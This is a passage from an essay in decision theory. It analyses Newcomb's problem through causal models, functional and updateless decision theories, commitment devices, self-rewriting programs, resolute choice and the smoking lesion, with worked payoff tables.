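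The remaining option keeps both copies but forbids interventions that make them differ. The equations are those of the shared model, and the ban is an extra rule outside the program. Anyone who sets A to "two" must set D to "two" in the same step. The advice is therefore the same as with the single node, but the assumption behind it is now explicit. One can ask what justifies the rule, or lift it for a different question, such as what a participant would receive if a bystander pushed the second box into her arms.

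### Two games

*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) argues that the dispute comes from an incomplete description of the problem. Benford had worked with Newcomb and often discussed the problem with him. Newcomb said he would take just the one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

They imagine two reasoners, Fearful and Realist, who each reason correctly but assume different games. Fearful thinks that the predictor controls how the prediction depends on the choice, P(prediction | choice), and that the agent controls the overall probability of each choice. If the predictor is accurate, it follows that the agent should one-box with probability 1. Realist thinks that the predictor controls the overall probability of each prediction. The agent then picks a probability for each choice, which has to be the same whatever the prediction was, because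 she doesn't know it. On these assumptions, she should two-box with probability 1.

The two games are incompatible. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about either choice, as Fearful assumes, and the agent one-boxes half the time. Then she one-boxes 99% of the time when the box is full and 1% of the time when it is empty. Realist's game requires these two percentages to be equal, which is possible only if she always makes the same choice. Wolpert and Benford prove that the same is true for any accuracy above one half, and they conclude that perfect prediction is irrelevant. Anyone who states the problem has to specify which game it describes. In a variant where the agent first picks the game and the predictor is perfect, Realist's game is better only if the opaque box is more than 99.9% likely to be full.

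Wolpert and Benford see it as an advantage that their analysis needs no concept of causation. But a causal model can represent both games in one program. Fearful picks a distribution for D, and Realist replaces the line for A. If Realist replaces it with a coin toss, the predictor will be right only half the time. This is not a contradiction, because the 99% accuracy describes the program before the replacement, and interventions are meant to break correlations. A defender of CDT can accept all of this. The proof does expose the common mistake of holding the predictor's accuracy fixed while treating the act as independent of the prediction.

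Writing down the two games doesn't show which one the agent is in. The story bears on the question, since it puts the prediction first. Wolpert and Benford observe that ordinary game theory could represent Fearful's game only by letting the agent move before the predictor, which reverses the order in the story. Realist can cite that order, and Fearful can cite the predictor's record. They could already disagree on these grounds before anyone wrote down the two games.

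### Which changes may one consider?

Koppel thought that a concept from his work on software would help. In *Demystifying Dependence*, Koppel and Jackson (2020) try to define what programmers mean when they say that one piece of code depends on another. They start from the idea that A depends on B if changing B can change A. Without further limits, this makes everything depend on everything, since almost any part of a program can be changed in a way that crashes the whole program. They therefore limit which changes one may consider, and call this limit a super-specification, or super-spec.

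Their example comes from a debugging project that gathered statistics from users' computers to find which conditions correlated with crashes. Suppose crashes correlate with texts of more than 1,000 characters. To test whether long texts cause them, one could lengthen a text and see whether the program crashes. If the program stores the length as a number next to the text, it is easy to overwrite only the number, but the program will then crash regardless of the original bug, because the number no longer matches the text. Koppel and Jackson call this an invalid intervention. A suitable super-spec permits only changes that keep the number and the text in agreement.

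In his exchange with Leong, Koppel proposed the same treatment for Newcomb's problem, where the predicted two-boxing has to match the actual two-boxing. He wrote that ordinary causal graphs can express this only by merging the two into one node, while a super-spec allows more flexibility. This is the same rule that keeps two copies equal. With a predictor that errs 1% of the time, the rule has to link the act to D, the state that the predictor reads, because linking the act to P would rule out errors.

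The rule needs more justification than the fact that the act and the disposition never differ when nobody intervenes. Koppel and Jackson introduce causal models with a garden where the sprinkler never runs if it has rained. Someone who only watches the garden will never see rain and a running sprinkler together, but it still makes sense to ask what would happen to the grass if we switched the sprinkler on in the rain. Interventions are meant to let us ask about combinations that never occur on their own.

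Two-boxers think of the act and the prediction as being like the sprinkler and the rain, separate things that a mechanism keeps from coinciding. Anyone who reaches the switch can override that mechanism. Koppel's super-spec makes the act and the prediction like a text and its length, which are one thing recorded twice. Someone who changes only the number damages the record without making the text any longer.

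Koppel and Jackson hold that a program's text generally contains too little information to determine which changes are reasonable, and that the answer can vary with the question. A software engineer may conclude that a fault in one module can't affect another, while a security engineer, who has to consider injected code, may not. A super-spec is thus a precise way to write down the chosen comparison, but the reasons for choosing it have to come from elsewhere.

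### What the earlier node stands for

Spohn looks for those reasons in the psychology of deciding. He had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976 but changed his mind without, in his view, giving up CDT. His graphs distinguish the act from the decision that produces it, a complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. In 1982, the philosopher Ellery Eells had drawn the problem with a separate node for the intention. In his graph, an unknown factor causes both the prediction and the intention, and the intention causes the act. Someone who knows her own intention learns nothing more about that factor from her act, so for her the act and the prediction are independent, and she should take both boxes.

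Spohn proposes that the unknown factor may simply be the intention itself, which would cause the act directly and the prediction by a separate route. He writes that if deciding to one-box makes it likely that the box is full, it is obviously rational to decide that way and then carry it out. The shared model has the same causal structure, with D as the intention.

Spohn can also account for the backward arrow. If we delete the intention from his graph, the act and the prediction remain correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. When decision theorists advise an agent, they remove all arrows that lead *into* an act, because the act is hers to settle. This would remove an arrow from the prediction to the act, along with the information that the two have a common cause. Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the act to the prediction, backward in time, and calls it a "shadow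 arrow". It represents the common cause that the smaller graph omits. Although this arrow looked absurd earlier, it gives the right values, provided that the agent really chooses at the intention.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argues that a causal graph needs more than physical causes. Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both transistor by transistor. You know the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but you haven't worked out which. In an ordinary causal graph, once you know both machines' complete starting states, their displays should be independent, because you have nothing left to learn about their common causes. You would then assign a probability of 1/4 to seeing 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune. But you actually expect both screens to show the same number, and you could learn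 what one shows by looking at the other.

Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the calculation, with an arrow to each screen. This node is separate from the factory that made the machines, because you already know everything the factory contributed. The node represents uncertainty about logic, which behaves in a graph like uncertainty about a cause. He warns against imagining it as a number that floats in space and pushes on calculators.

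Yudkowsky then treats the agent's decision as the result of a calculation too. His agent, Andy, has a mind that can be copied and run exactly. Andy arrives at 7 a.m., and the predictor copies him, runs the copy through the experiment and fills the box according to what the copy does. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. Barring a hardware fault, the copy must make the same choice as Andy, just as the calculators on Neptune and in Mongolia must give the same answer. Yudkowsky's theory places the choice at the result that both Andy and the copy compute, so Andy takes one box.

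FDT is the successor to this theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. The predictor need not run a copy of the agent. An accurate mental model of how she decides is enough, and an inaccurate one weakens the dependence without removing it. The agent imagines her decision function returning "one" and then "two", each time adjusting the prediction to match, to the extent that the predictor is reliable. This leaves only two scenarios, a box that is 99% likely to be full and a box that is 99% likely to be empty, so she one-boxes. Koppel described FDT as intervening on the input to a decision procedure instead of its output, which is close but not quite right, because FDT varies the output everywhere the function runs.

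MacDermott and colleagues put all of these theories on one kind of graph. They give every variable a second node for its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The act's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, and the prediction's mechanism depends on that rule. EDT conditions on the act, which is evidence about the rule and therefore about the prediction. CDT intervenes on the act, which cuts it off from the rule, while FDT intervenes on the rule itself.

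The graph also shows that one-boxing does not require a special concept of logical dependence. A version of CDT that intervenes on the rule, which MacDermott and colleagues call updateless CDT, also one-boxes, because the prediction is an ordinary physical effect of the rule. Updateless CDT and FDT lead to different choices in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent and an opponent with identical source code each choose to cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares use payoffs that match Newcomb's problem. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. The agent's rule and the twin's rule both come from the same code, but neither physically causes the other. Changing the agent's rule therefore leaves the twin's as it was, so updateless CDT defects. FDT treats the change as a change in what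 the code does wherever it runs, so it cooperates.

| Graph | Common source of act and prediction | What the agent sets | Advice with closed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eells | An unknown factor | The act | Two-box |
| Spohn | The intention | The intention | One-box |
| Yudkowsky | The result of a computation | That result | One-box |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The decision function | Its output, wherever it runs | One-box |
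| MacDermott and colleagues, CDT | The decision rule | The act | Two-box |
| MacDermott and colleagues, updateless CDT | The decision rule | The rule, as a physical state | One-box |

The twin case also matters for Newcomb's problem, because the problem leaves open how the predictor works. If the predictor examines the agent herself, changing her disposition beforehand changes the prediction. But if it runs a program that comes from the same source as she does, its relation to her is the same as the twin's. A physical change to her alone would then not affect the prediction, and only a theory with a logical node would still recommend one-boxing.

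### Is the disposition still open?

A two-boxer can accept the common source in every one of these graphs and object that, by the time anyone is choosing, it lies in the past. To see the force of the objection, give the disposition a date:

```
D1 = U     (the agent's state when the predictor reads it)
P  = D1 if N is "correct", the opposite of D1 if N is "error"
D2 = D1    (the agent's state in front of the boxes)
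A  = D2
```

Setting D1 favours one-boxing, as before. Setting D2 doesn't affect P, so it has the same values as setting the act and favours two-boxing. A surgeon who operates on Andy at half past six also changes the copy, while one who operates at half past seven changes only Andy. Moving the choice from the act to the disposition therefore supports one-boxing only if the agent can choose the disposition that the predictor has already read. If a disposition is a physical state at a particular time, she can't, and the objection succeeds against Koppel's claim that his graph represents the usual story. Leong's agent, who has only now started to think about the problem, can set D2 at most.

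Spohn anticipated the objection and has two answers. First, an agent cannot see herself as deciding twice about the same act. If she regards D2 as open, she admits that D1 was never a decision, because being decided includes refusing to reconsider. Second, she may have been committed to one-boxing all along without ever having thought about it, and deliberation merely reveals the commitment. People have many beliefs like this; most have never asked themselves whether there are polar bears in Africa, but their answer has long been settled. Spohn concedes that a commitment nobody has reflected on sounds strange and that this may be the weak part of his account. He is more confident about the toxin puzzle, where someone offers a person money for deciding tonight to drink something nasty tomorrow. There, the early decision is part of the request.

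The polar bears make it plausible that a predictor could read a choice in someone who has never heard of Newcomb's problem, but they answer the objection less well. If deliberation only reveals a commitment, then a person who discovers that she is committed to two-boxing has received no advice, and a person who discovers no commitment is back to setting D2. Spohn suggests that simply being rational is enough to have been committed early, but the two sides' disagreement is over whether a rational person would have that commitment.

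FDT avoids the objection by treating the output of a decision function as independent of when it is computed. The sum of 6,288 and 1,048 is the same this week and next, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that their agent likewise doesn't imagine her decision function returning different outputs on different days for the same input. She treats D1 and D2 as two readings of one result. This reasoning provides the justification that Koppel's super-spec lacked.

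However, this changes what "open" means. The function's output is as settled as the product of 678 and 987, and it is open only in the sense that the agent has not computed it yet. A two-boxer will answer that the content of the opaque box is also settled and unknown to her, and that this doesn't let her choose it. Defenders of FDT can reply that her present reasoning is a run of the function, so whatever she concludes is what the function returns, whereas looking at the box would not make her the source of what it holds. Someone who already thinks that a deterministic process can make choices should find this acceptable, since all such choices are open in the same way.

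This approach raises Leong's question about which other things to revise. Imagining that the function returns "two" when it in fact returns "one" means imagining a logical falsehood, and one needs a rule for what else would then be different. MacDermott and colleagues judge that no sufficiently formal rule exists, so that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find the probabilities it needs. This difficulty is easy to miss in Newcomb's problem because the one figure that matters, the predictor's accuracy, is given. Even then, the agent must assume that the accuracy comes from modelling her reasoning, which a 99% record doesn't establish.

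Updateless CDT needs no such rule. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could measure its probabilities by randomly assigning people decision rules, whereas the experiment for ordinary CDT assigns acts. If the experimenter assigns the rules before the predictor looks, people with the one-boxing rule finish $979,000 ahead on average. If the experimenter assigns acts without the predictor's knowledge, people who take both boxes finish $1,000 ahead. Neither side has reason to dispute these results. One-boxers can say that the trial of acts is a poor guide for a deliberating agent, because it requires assignments that the predictor can't foresee, and the predictor foresees deliberate choices very well. Two-boxers can reply that doctors use randomised trials to advise patients who will choose for themselves, and that a drug doesn't work differently because somebody chose to take it. They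 can add that the trial of rules measures the effect of an intervention made before the prediction, but the agent who wants advice is already in front of the boxes.

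## A commitment offered before or after the prediction

An agent who would like to change her disposition before the prediction might pay somebody to do it. Suppose a firm sells a device that makes its buyer one-box, such as an operation or a contract with a penalty clause, and a predictor who examines her afterwards can detect it. How much she should pay depends on when the firm offers the device and on which decision theory she follows.

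Take a follower of CDT who knows that, left alone, she will take both boxes. If the firm calls before the predictor reads her, the device replaces the line for D1, her disposition at the time of the reading. The device therefore does what an intervention on the disposition does in the model. With it she expects $990,000 and without it $11,000, so she should pay up to $979,000. For a predictor of accuracy p, the highest sensible price is

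(2p − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

which is $199,000 at 60% accuracy and falls to zero at 50.05%, the threshold that Gardner's readers found for one-boxing.

If the firm calls after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, the device replaces only the line for D2, her disposition in front of the boxes. If m is her probability that the million is there, she expects m × $1,000,000 + $1,000 without the device and m × $1,000,000 with it. The device therefore costs her $1,000 whatever m is, and the firm would have to pay her that much to accept it.

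In an intermediate case, the predictor scans her at six, the firm calls at seven, and the predictor fills the box at eight, using only the scan. The scan is detailed enough to show whether she will buy the device. The box is still empty when she decides, but buying at seven doesn't alter a scan from six. CDT therefore assigns the same values as for the late offer, and she declines. The predictor foresaw this, so it will probably leave the box empty. For CDT, the deadline for buying is the moment when the predictor collects its information. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, puts the boundary between the two stages of the problem at that moment.

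| When the firm calls | CDT, without the device | CDT, with the device | Value of the device to a CDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | $11,000 | $990,000 | $979,000 |
| After the scan, which foresaw her answer | m × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | m × $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| After the predictor has filled the box | m × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | m × $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |

An agent may not know whether the scan has happened. If r is her probability that it is still to come, the device is worth $980,000 × r − $1,000 to her, so she should accept it if it is free and r exceeds 1/980, or about 0.1%. Followers of CDT who expect to face such boxes someday therefore have good reason to bind themselves early rather than wait until they are sure about the timing.

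A follower of EDT declines the device at all three times, at any price above zero, because she will take one box anyway. As long as she hasn't looked inside the box, one-boxing is worth $990,000 to her and two-boxing $11,000, since her act is equally good evidence about the prediction whether the predictor reads her tomorrow or read her last week. The two theories differ more if both agents fear that seeing the cash will make them take both boxes. If the firm calls between the scan and the filling of the box, the EDT agent would pay up to $979,000, because she treats her purchase as evidence that the predictor foresaw it. The CDT agent, with the same weakness and the same beliefs about the predictor, would pay nothing.

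### A contract in two steps

These offers involve two decisions, whether to buy and then how many boxes to take, but causal and evidential decision theory in their textbook forms each cover only one. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both theories to an agent who acts, observes something, and acts again. A hidden state, such as the content of the opaque box, is correlated with her actions and affects what she observes. The agent reasons backwards from her last decision, so she never counts on a later act that she would refuse to carry out.

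EDT can be extended to sequences of decisions in two ways. An action-based agent treats only her next act as evidence about the hidden state. A policy-based agent also counts everything she would do later under her policy, including in situations that may never arise. Everitt and colleagues describe the first kind of evidence as "what I do next" and the second as "the kind of agent I am".

Their example of the difference is a parasite that makes people fond of cats and later lowers their utility by 10. Half the population carries it, and having a doctor remove it lowers utility by 4. Someone who doesn't go to the doctor may meet a kitten. Carriers usually pet it and other people usually don't, so petting is evidence of having the parasite, and both kinds of EDT agent would refrain. The policy-based agent treats the fact that she would refrain as evidence that she isn't a carrier, even before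 a kitten appears. Given the example's probabilities, she expects to lose about 3.5 without treatment, so she skips the doctor. The action-based agent expects to lose about 4.3, so she goes to the doctor.

CDT has only one extension. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next act alone, because an act set by intervention reveals nothing about the hidden state. Updateless CDT lets an agent influence the prediction only because its graph has a separate node for the agent's rule. In Everitt and colleagues' framework, a policy is a list of future acts, so an agent who wants to influence the prediction has to act before it is made.

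For $300,000, the agent can sign a contract that requires her to pay $2,000 if she two-boxes. The penalty turns the usual $1,000 advantage of two-boxing into a $1,000 disadvantage, so even a follower of CDT will take one box after signing. The predictor errs 1% of the time about agents who haven't signed, but it always fills the opaque box for those who have.

| Policy | Value under both forms of EDT | Value under CDT |
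|---|---|---|
| Sign, then one-box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, then two-box | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, then one-box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, then two-box | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Both EDT agents refuse to sign and one-box. The CDT agent pays $300,000 to sign and also one-boxes. If she can sign only after the prediction, she refuses and takes both boxes.

The last figure in the table is questionable. The CDT agent values refusing at $501,000 because the model gives the box an even chance of being full, whatever she knows about herself. But Everitt and colleagues describe her as knowing that she favours two-boxing, and if she also knows how accurate the predictor is, she should expect only $11,000 from refusing. At a price of $300,000, she would sign on either estimate. At $600,000, the agent in the table would refuse, expecting $501,000, and would receive $11,000 on average,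 although signing would have left her with $400,000. With accurate beliefs about herself, she would pay up to $989,000, which is $10,000 more than in the shared model because this contract also removes the predictor's errors.

### Rewriting the decision rule

A computer program might not need the firm, since it could replace its own decision rule. The online reference work Arbital describes the result in its entry *Son of CDT*. Suppose a program that follows CDT can rewrite itself at seven o'clock. It expects to meet two predictors, one that scanned it at six and one that will scan it at eight. As before, m is the probability that the earlier predictor has filled its box.

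| Rule written at seven | Predictor that scans at eight | Predictor that scanned at six |
|---|---|---|
| Always two-box | $11,000 | m × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Always one-box | $990,000 | m × $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if the scan came after seven | $990,000 | m × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The rule with the time clause does at least as well as either alternative against both predictors, so the program writes it. Writing it causes the eight o'clock predictor to fill the box. It has no effect on the six o'clock predictor, and a rule that one-boxed there as well would give up $1,000 without gaining anything. If the earlier predictor could work out from its scan what the program would write, it left the box empty, and the successor collects about $11,000. A program disposed to write "always one-box" would have collected $990,000. The CDT program can know this at seven, but it still has no causal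 reason to write anything else.

The distinction depends on whether the predictor's information comes from before or after the rewrite, even if the prediction itself comes later. A predictor that fills its box at nine using the six o'clock scan belongs in the right-hand column. According to Arbital, if the successor writes further programs, they all use the time when the first CDT agent wrote code as their cutoff, not the time when they were created.

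A defender of CDT can find this reasonable, because seven o'clock was the program's first chance to change its rule. But the successor does not follow CDT. When the eight o'clock predictor has already filled the box, the successor still leaves the extra $1,000 behind, which is a mistake by CDT's standards. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham uses the term *self-recommending* for a decision rule that ranks no way of behaving above the way its followers behave. CDT is not self-recommending here. One can excuse such a failure when it comes from an agent's expecting to forget things, change her desires or slip up, but the program expects none of these. It replaces CDT because CDT, correctly applied, would cost it $979,000.

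### The argument from plans

Most people can neither rewrite themselves nor find a firm to bind them. There is still an argument that they should one-box. If a plan was best when an agent could make it, and she has since learned nothing relevant, she should carry it out. One-boxing was the best plan before the prediction. The agent has learned nothing relevant since then, because she always knew that a prediction was coming and the box is closed, and she wants the same things as before. So she should take one box.

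Followers of CDT accept that the plan was the best one but deny that she should keep it. In the shared model, making the plan early sets D1, while carrying it out sets only D2. She has nothing new to enter in the factual half of a twin network, so abduction gives the same result in both cases, and they differ in which equation she replaces. She does learn that the prediction is now in the past, but she knew that this time would come, and her estimate of the predictor's accuracy stays the same. The later time matters to CDT because it changes what she can affect.

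Burgess holds that you should commit yourself to one-boxing before the predictor has its information, but that two-boxing is rational afterwards. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) compares this to the toxin puzzle, where the reward is for deciding to drink a toxin, not for drinking it. In both cases a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it.

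An agent will find it hard to follow both halves of this advice by resolve alone. If she expects to take both boxes because she will have good reason to when the time comes, she hasn't committed herself, and the predictor can see that. Meacham distinguishes between binding yourself with an extra option that leads straight to the outcome of a plan and binding yourself with extra willpower. The extra option is valuable to followers of standard decision theory, but extra willpower is not, since an agent who used it to carry out a plan that her theory rejects would no longer be following the theory. Burgess's two stages therefore conflict for someone who has only her own resolve, but not for someone who can sign a contract or have an operation.

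A defender of CDT also needs a general reason to think that a good plan may be bad to carry out. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2021) offers one in response to Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance puzzle. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing the contents, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, while the opposite bet wins $75 or loses $25.

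| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The agent trusts the predictor, so once she has decided about the boxes, she will bet that it was right. Knowing this, she may either one-box or two-box under CDT, depending on what she thinks the predictor expected. But whatever the prediction was, one-boxing and betting "right" pays $50 less than two-boxing and betting "wrong", and two-boxing and betting "right" pays $50 less than one-boxing and betting "wrong". Either way, she knows that another course would have paid more. Ahmed concludes that CDT can't consistently rely on dominance. If dominance is a good principle for single acts, it should be equally good for sequences of acts, where CDT violates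 it.

Schwarz answers that the principle is about making the most of what you control, and at any moment you control only your present act. He thinks an agent should treat her future acts like another person's. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma could have done better together, but neither could have brought this about alone, so neither made a mistake. In the same way, the agent in Newcomb Insurance can't choose among the four plans, because each combines a choice of box with a bet. She doesn't control her later bet when she picks a box, or her earlier choice when she bets.

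This answer also explains why a CDT agent would pay $979,000 for the device, since it would give her control over someone whose choices matter to her and whom she can't otherwise direct. The drawback of the view is that it treats a person's later self as someone else even when her beliefs and desires are stable. People ordinarily seem able to decide today what they will do tomorrow, and then do it because they decided to. If they can, Schwarz's comparison with two separate players leaves out this ability. Whether the ability gives them a *reason* to forgo $1,000 is a separate question.

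### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Both sides expect followers of EDT to leave far richer than followers of CDT, and one-boxers use this as an argument for their view. "Why Ain'cha Rich?", a short 1981 paper that David Lewis named after the one-boxers' taunt, replies that the predictor reserved the riches for people it expected to be irrational. When the two-boxers chose, there was usually no million for them to take. They did as well as they could, since taking only one box would have left them $1,000 poorer.

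Meacham thinks this reply achieves little. It shows that CDT is consistent, which nobody doubted, and a follower of EDT will answer that if a predictor reliably rewards an act in advance, the act is rational. A better reply would produce cases in which EDT makes people poor, but these are hard to construct. Schwarz, in a later piece, describes a variant called Newcomb's Revenge, in which the million goes to agents with a two-boxing disposition. If the disposition concerns this very choice and the predictor is again 99% accurate, two-boxers average $991,000 and one-boxers $10,000. But a follower of EDT who knows the rules will also take both boxes, and so will do as well as a follower of CDT. As Lewis noted, penalising whatever EDT recommends generally changes the recommendation.

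Frank Arntzenius found a case that avoids this difficulty. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2. A bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. A follower of CDT ignores the announcement, since it has no influence on the game, and backs the Yankees every time for an expected profit of $7. A follower of EDT reasons that if she is going to win, the Red Sox bet wins her $2 instead of $1, and if she is going to lose, it loses her $1 instead of $2. She therefore backs the Red Sox whatever the predictor announces, for an expected loss of $7.

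One can compare the two cases by asking how much a follower of each theory would pay beforehand to avoid acting on its later advice. With the closed boxes, a follower of CDT would pay up to $979,000 and a follower of EDT nothing. With the baseball bets, a follower of CDT would pay nothing, and a follower of EDT would pay up to $14 to commit herself to betting on the Yankees before the announcements begin. EDT gets into trouble when the agent receives information from the predictor before she acts, while CDT gets into trouble without any such information.

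Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne don't think that such trouble counts against a theory. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another, each in less time than the last. She is expelled from Eden if she accepts infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, for example, she would keep both Eden and most of the apple. They conclude that she lacks a useful ability, that of binding herself, and that her decision theory is not at fault. Meacham gives the name "Binding Principle" to the general claim that a bad result does not count against a theory if only agents who can't bind themselves suffer it.

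Defenders of CDT should be wary of the Binding Principle, because under it the argument from wealth favours EDT. The principle excuses EDT's losses at baseball, because an EDT agent who could bind herself would have backed the Yankees. It also excuses CDT's losses with closed boxes when the agent could bind herself before the scan. But if the predictor made its prediction before she was born, she cannot bind herself early enough to influence it. She still two-boxes and gets $1,000, and the principle does not excuse that loss.

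Meacham rejects the principle. If someone can't bind herself, saying that she would be fine if she could only describes a different situation. That excuse would work only if no theory could help her in her actual situation, and he shows that some can. Without the principle, both theories sometimes leave their followers predictably poorer than they need to be, so one can either stop judging theories by wealth or be dissatisfied with both.

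### Theories that keep plans

The philosopher David Gauthier held that a disposition to choose is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other, and that acts expressing it are rational too. Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, in which an agent adopts a plan and follows it later, even if she would choose differently when starting afresh. On either view, an agent who adopted the one-boxing plan before the scan carries it out, expecting $990,000 and owing the firm nothing.

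This advantage is real, and followers of CDT needn't dispute it. They reject the inference from a good disposition to a good act. Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to defend that inference by treating a decision as a process that extends over time, like a golf swing. An effective swing includes a follow-through after the ball has left, although nothing the golfer does then can affect the ball. A rational person's intentions also cohere over time, and this links her choice to the state that the predictor read. The comparison explains well why resolute people exist and why predictors can recognise them. But suppose someone offers the golfer $1,000 to stop her swing once the ball is in the air. If she can't stop, she has no choice left to make. If she can, and the ball really is gone, it is hard to see why she shouldn't take the money.

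Gauthier's and McClennen's theories also have less to offer an agent who hears of the boxes for the first time after the prediction, as Chris Leong's did. Meacham points out that they rely on an earlier plan or commitment, and she never made one. His own proposal, *cohesive decision theory*, doesn't require one. It tells an agent to do now what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to, whether or not she ever thought about it. Formally, she considers every strategy S that assigns an act to each decision she might face, and chooses one that maximises

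sum over all possible worlds w of c(w : S) × u(w)

where u is the value she initially placed on each world and c(w : S) is her initial probability for that world on the supposition that she follows S. What she has learned since then can still affect her act, because a strategy can assign different acts to different states of information. It doesn't affect the ranking of the strategies.

An obvious objection is that she should act on what she believes now, not on what she believed at the start. Meacham replies that this assumes the standard theory. Another objection is that her first beliefs are no better a starting point than those she held at ten or at forty. He agrees that using her literal first beliefs would be arbitrary, and prefers the beliefs she ought to have with no evidence at all.

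The formula leaves open whether to read the supposition causally or evidentially, so the dispute between CDT and EDT recurs at the level of commitments. If the scan happens during her lifetime, both readings favour one-boxing, since she would have bound herself before it. They disagree if the predictor made the prediction before she existed, perhaps by looking at the genes she would inherit. The causal reading then favours two-boxing, because no commitment she could have made would have changed the prediction, while the evidential reading still favours one-boxing.

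## Smoking lesions and predictors who read genes

Followers of EDT do well with the closed boxes because they treat an act as evidence about its background. In the best-known objection to EDT, the smoking lesion, the same habit seems to lead them to the wrong choice. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this hypothetical case to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In it, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and, separately, lung cancer, so smokers get cancer more often than other people.

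Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. Of these, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. 80% of people with the lesion get cancer, as do 1% of those without it. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility, and cancer subtracts 100. She can't observe whether she has the lesion.

```
L = "yes" with probability 0.2, otherwise "no"                     (lesion)
W = "yes" with probability 11/12 if L is "yes", otherwise 1/12     (desire to smoke)
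A = "smoke" with probability 0.98 if W is "yes", otherwise 0.02    (act)
C = "yes" with probability 0.8 if L is "yes", otherwise 0.01       (cancer)
V = (1 if A is "smoke", otherwise 0) - (100 if C is "yes", otherwise 0)
```

Each chance in the program comes from its own background variable. The figures in the lines for W and A combine to give the 90% and the 10%.

A simple follower of EDT knows these statistics but nothing about her own desire. In the whole population, 26% smoke, and 18% both smoke and have the lesion. A smoker therefore has the lesion with probability 0.692 and gets cancer with probability 0.557, compared with 0.027 and 0.031 for a non-smoker. The agent's expected utility is 1 − 55.7 = −54.7 if she smokes and −3.1 if she abstains, so she abstains.

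In the twin network, what she in fact does changes the probability of the lesion, but the imagined act has no effect on cancer:

| What she in fact does | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | −54.7 | −55.7 |
| Abstains | −2.1 | −3.1 |

Smoking is better by 1 in both rows. As with the closed boxes, EDT compares the top left entry with the bottom right one.

Now suppose she resolves as a child either to smoke or to abstain, before any lesion has affected what she wants, and she keeps her resolution. The resolution replaces the line for A, and she has observed nothing, so her chance of cancer is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.168 whichever she chooses. Resolving to smoke is worth −15.8 and resolving to abstain is worth −16.8.

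The twin network and precommitment agree here because no act or resolution causes the lesion. It doesn't matter which variable one replaces, although the answer in the case of the closed boxes depended on that choice. A treatment that gave her the desire to smoke or took it away would also leave her chance of cancer at 16.8%. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a follower of CDT who would bind herself to one-box before the prediction would refuse a contract that binds her not to smoke, however early it takes effect.

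In this case, it is the simple follower of EDT who disagrees with her later self. As a child, she prefers that she smoke as an adult, because a resolution made in childhood is no evidence about the lesion. But she knows that, left alone, she will abstain as an adult, so she would pay up to 1 to bind herself to smoke.

### Knowing one's own desire

Some defenders of EDT accept that one should not smoke. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* is the standard statement of EDT, argued instead that a sophisticated follower of the theory would smoke. Eells assumed that the lesion can make a rational person smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look like the best option. If she knows what she believes and desires, she learns nothing more about the lesion from her act. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after an imaginary agent who feels a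 tickle in his little finger whenever the million is in the box, and so doesn't need his own choice as a clue.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in symbols. In the notation of the program, it starts from the premise that people with the same desire are equally likely to smoke whether or not they have the lesion:

P(A | W, lesion) = P(A | W, no lesion)

Independence runs both ways, so the act is no evidence about the lesion once W is known. The act is then no evidence about cancer either:

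P(C | W, A) = P(C | W)

In the program, someone who notices the desire in herself has the lesion with probability 0.733, whether she smokes or abstains. The probability is 0.022 for someone who notices that she lacks the desire.

| What she knows about her desire | EDT value of smoking | EDT value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −54.7 | −3.1 |
| She has it | −57.9 | −58.9 |
| She lacks it | −1.8 | −2.8 |

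The bad news comes from the desire, and an EDT agent who knows her desire has already received that news when she starts to choose. She therefore smokes, whatever the desire is.

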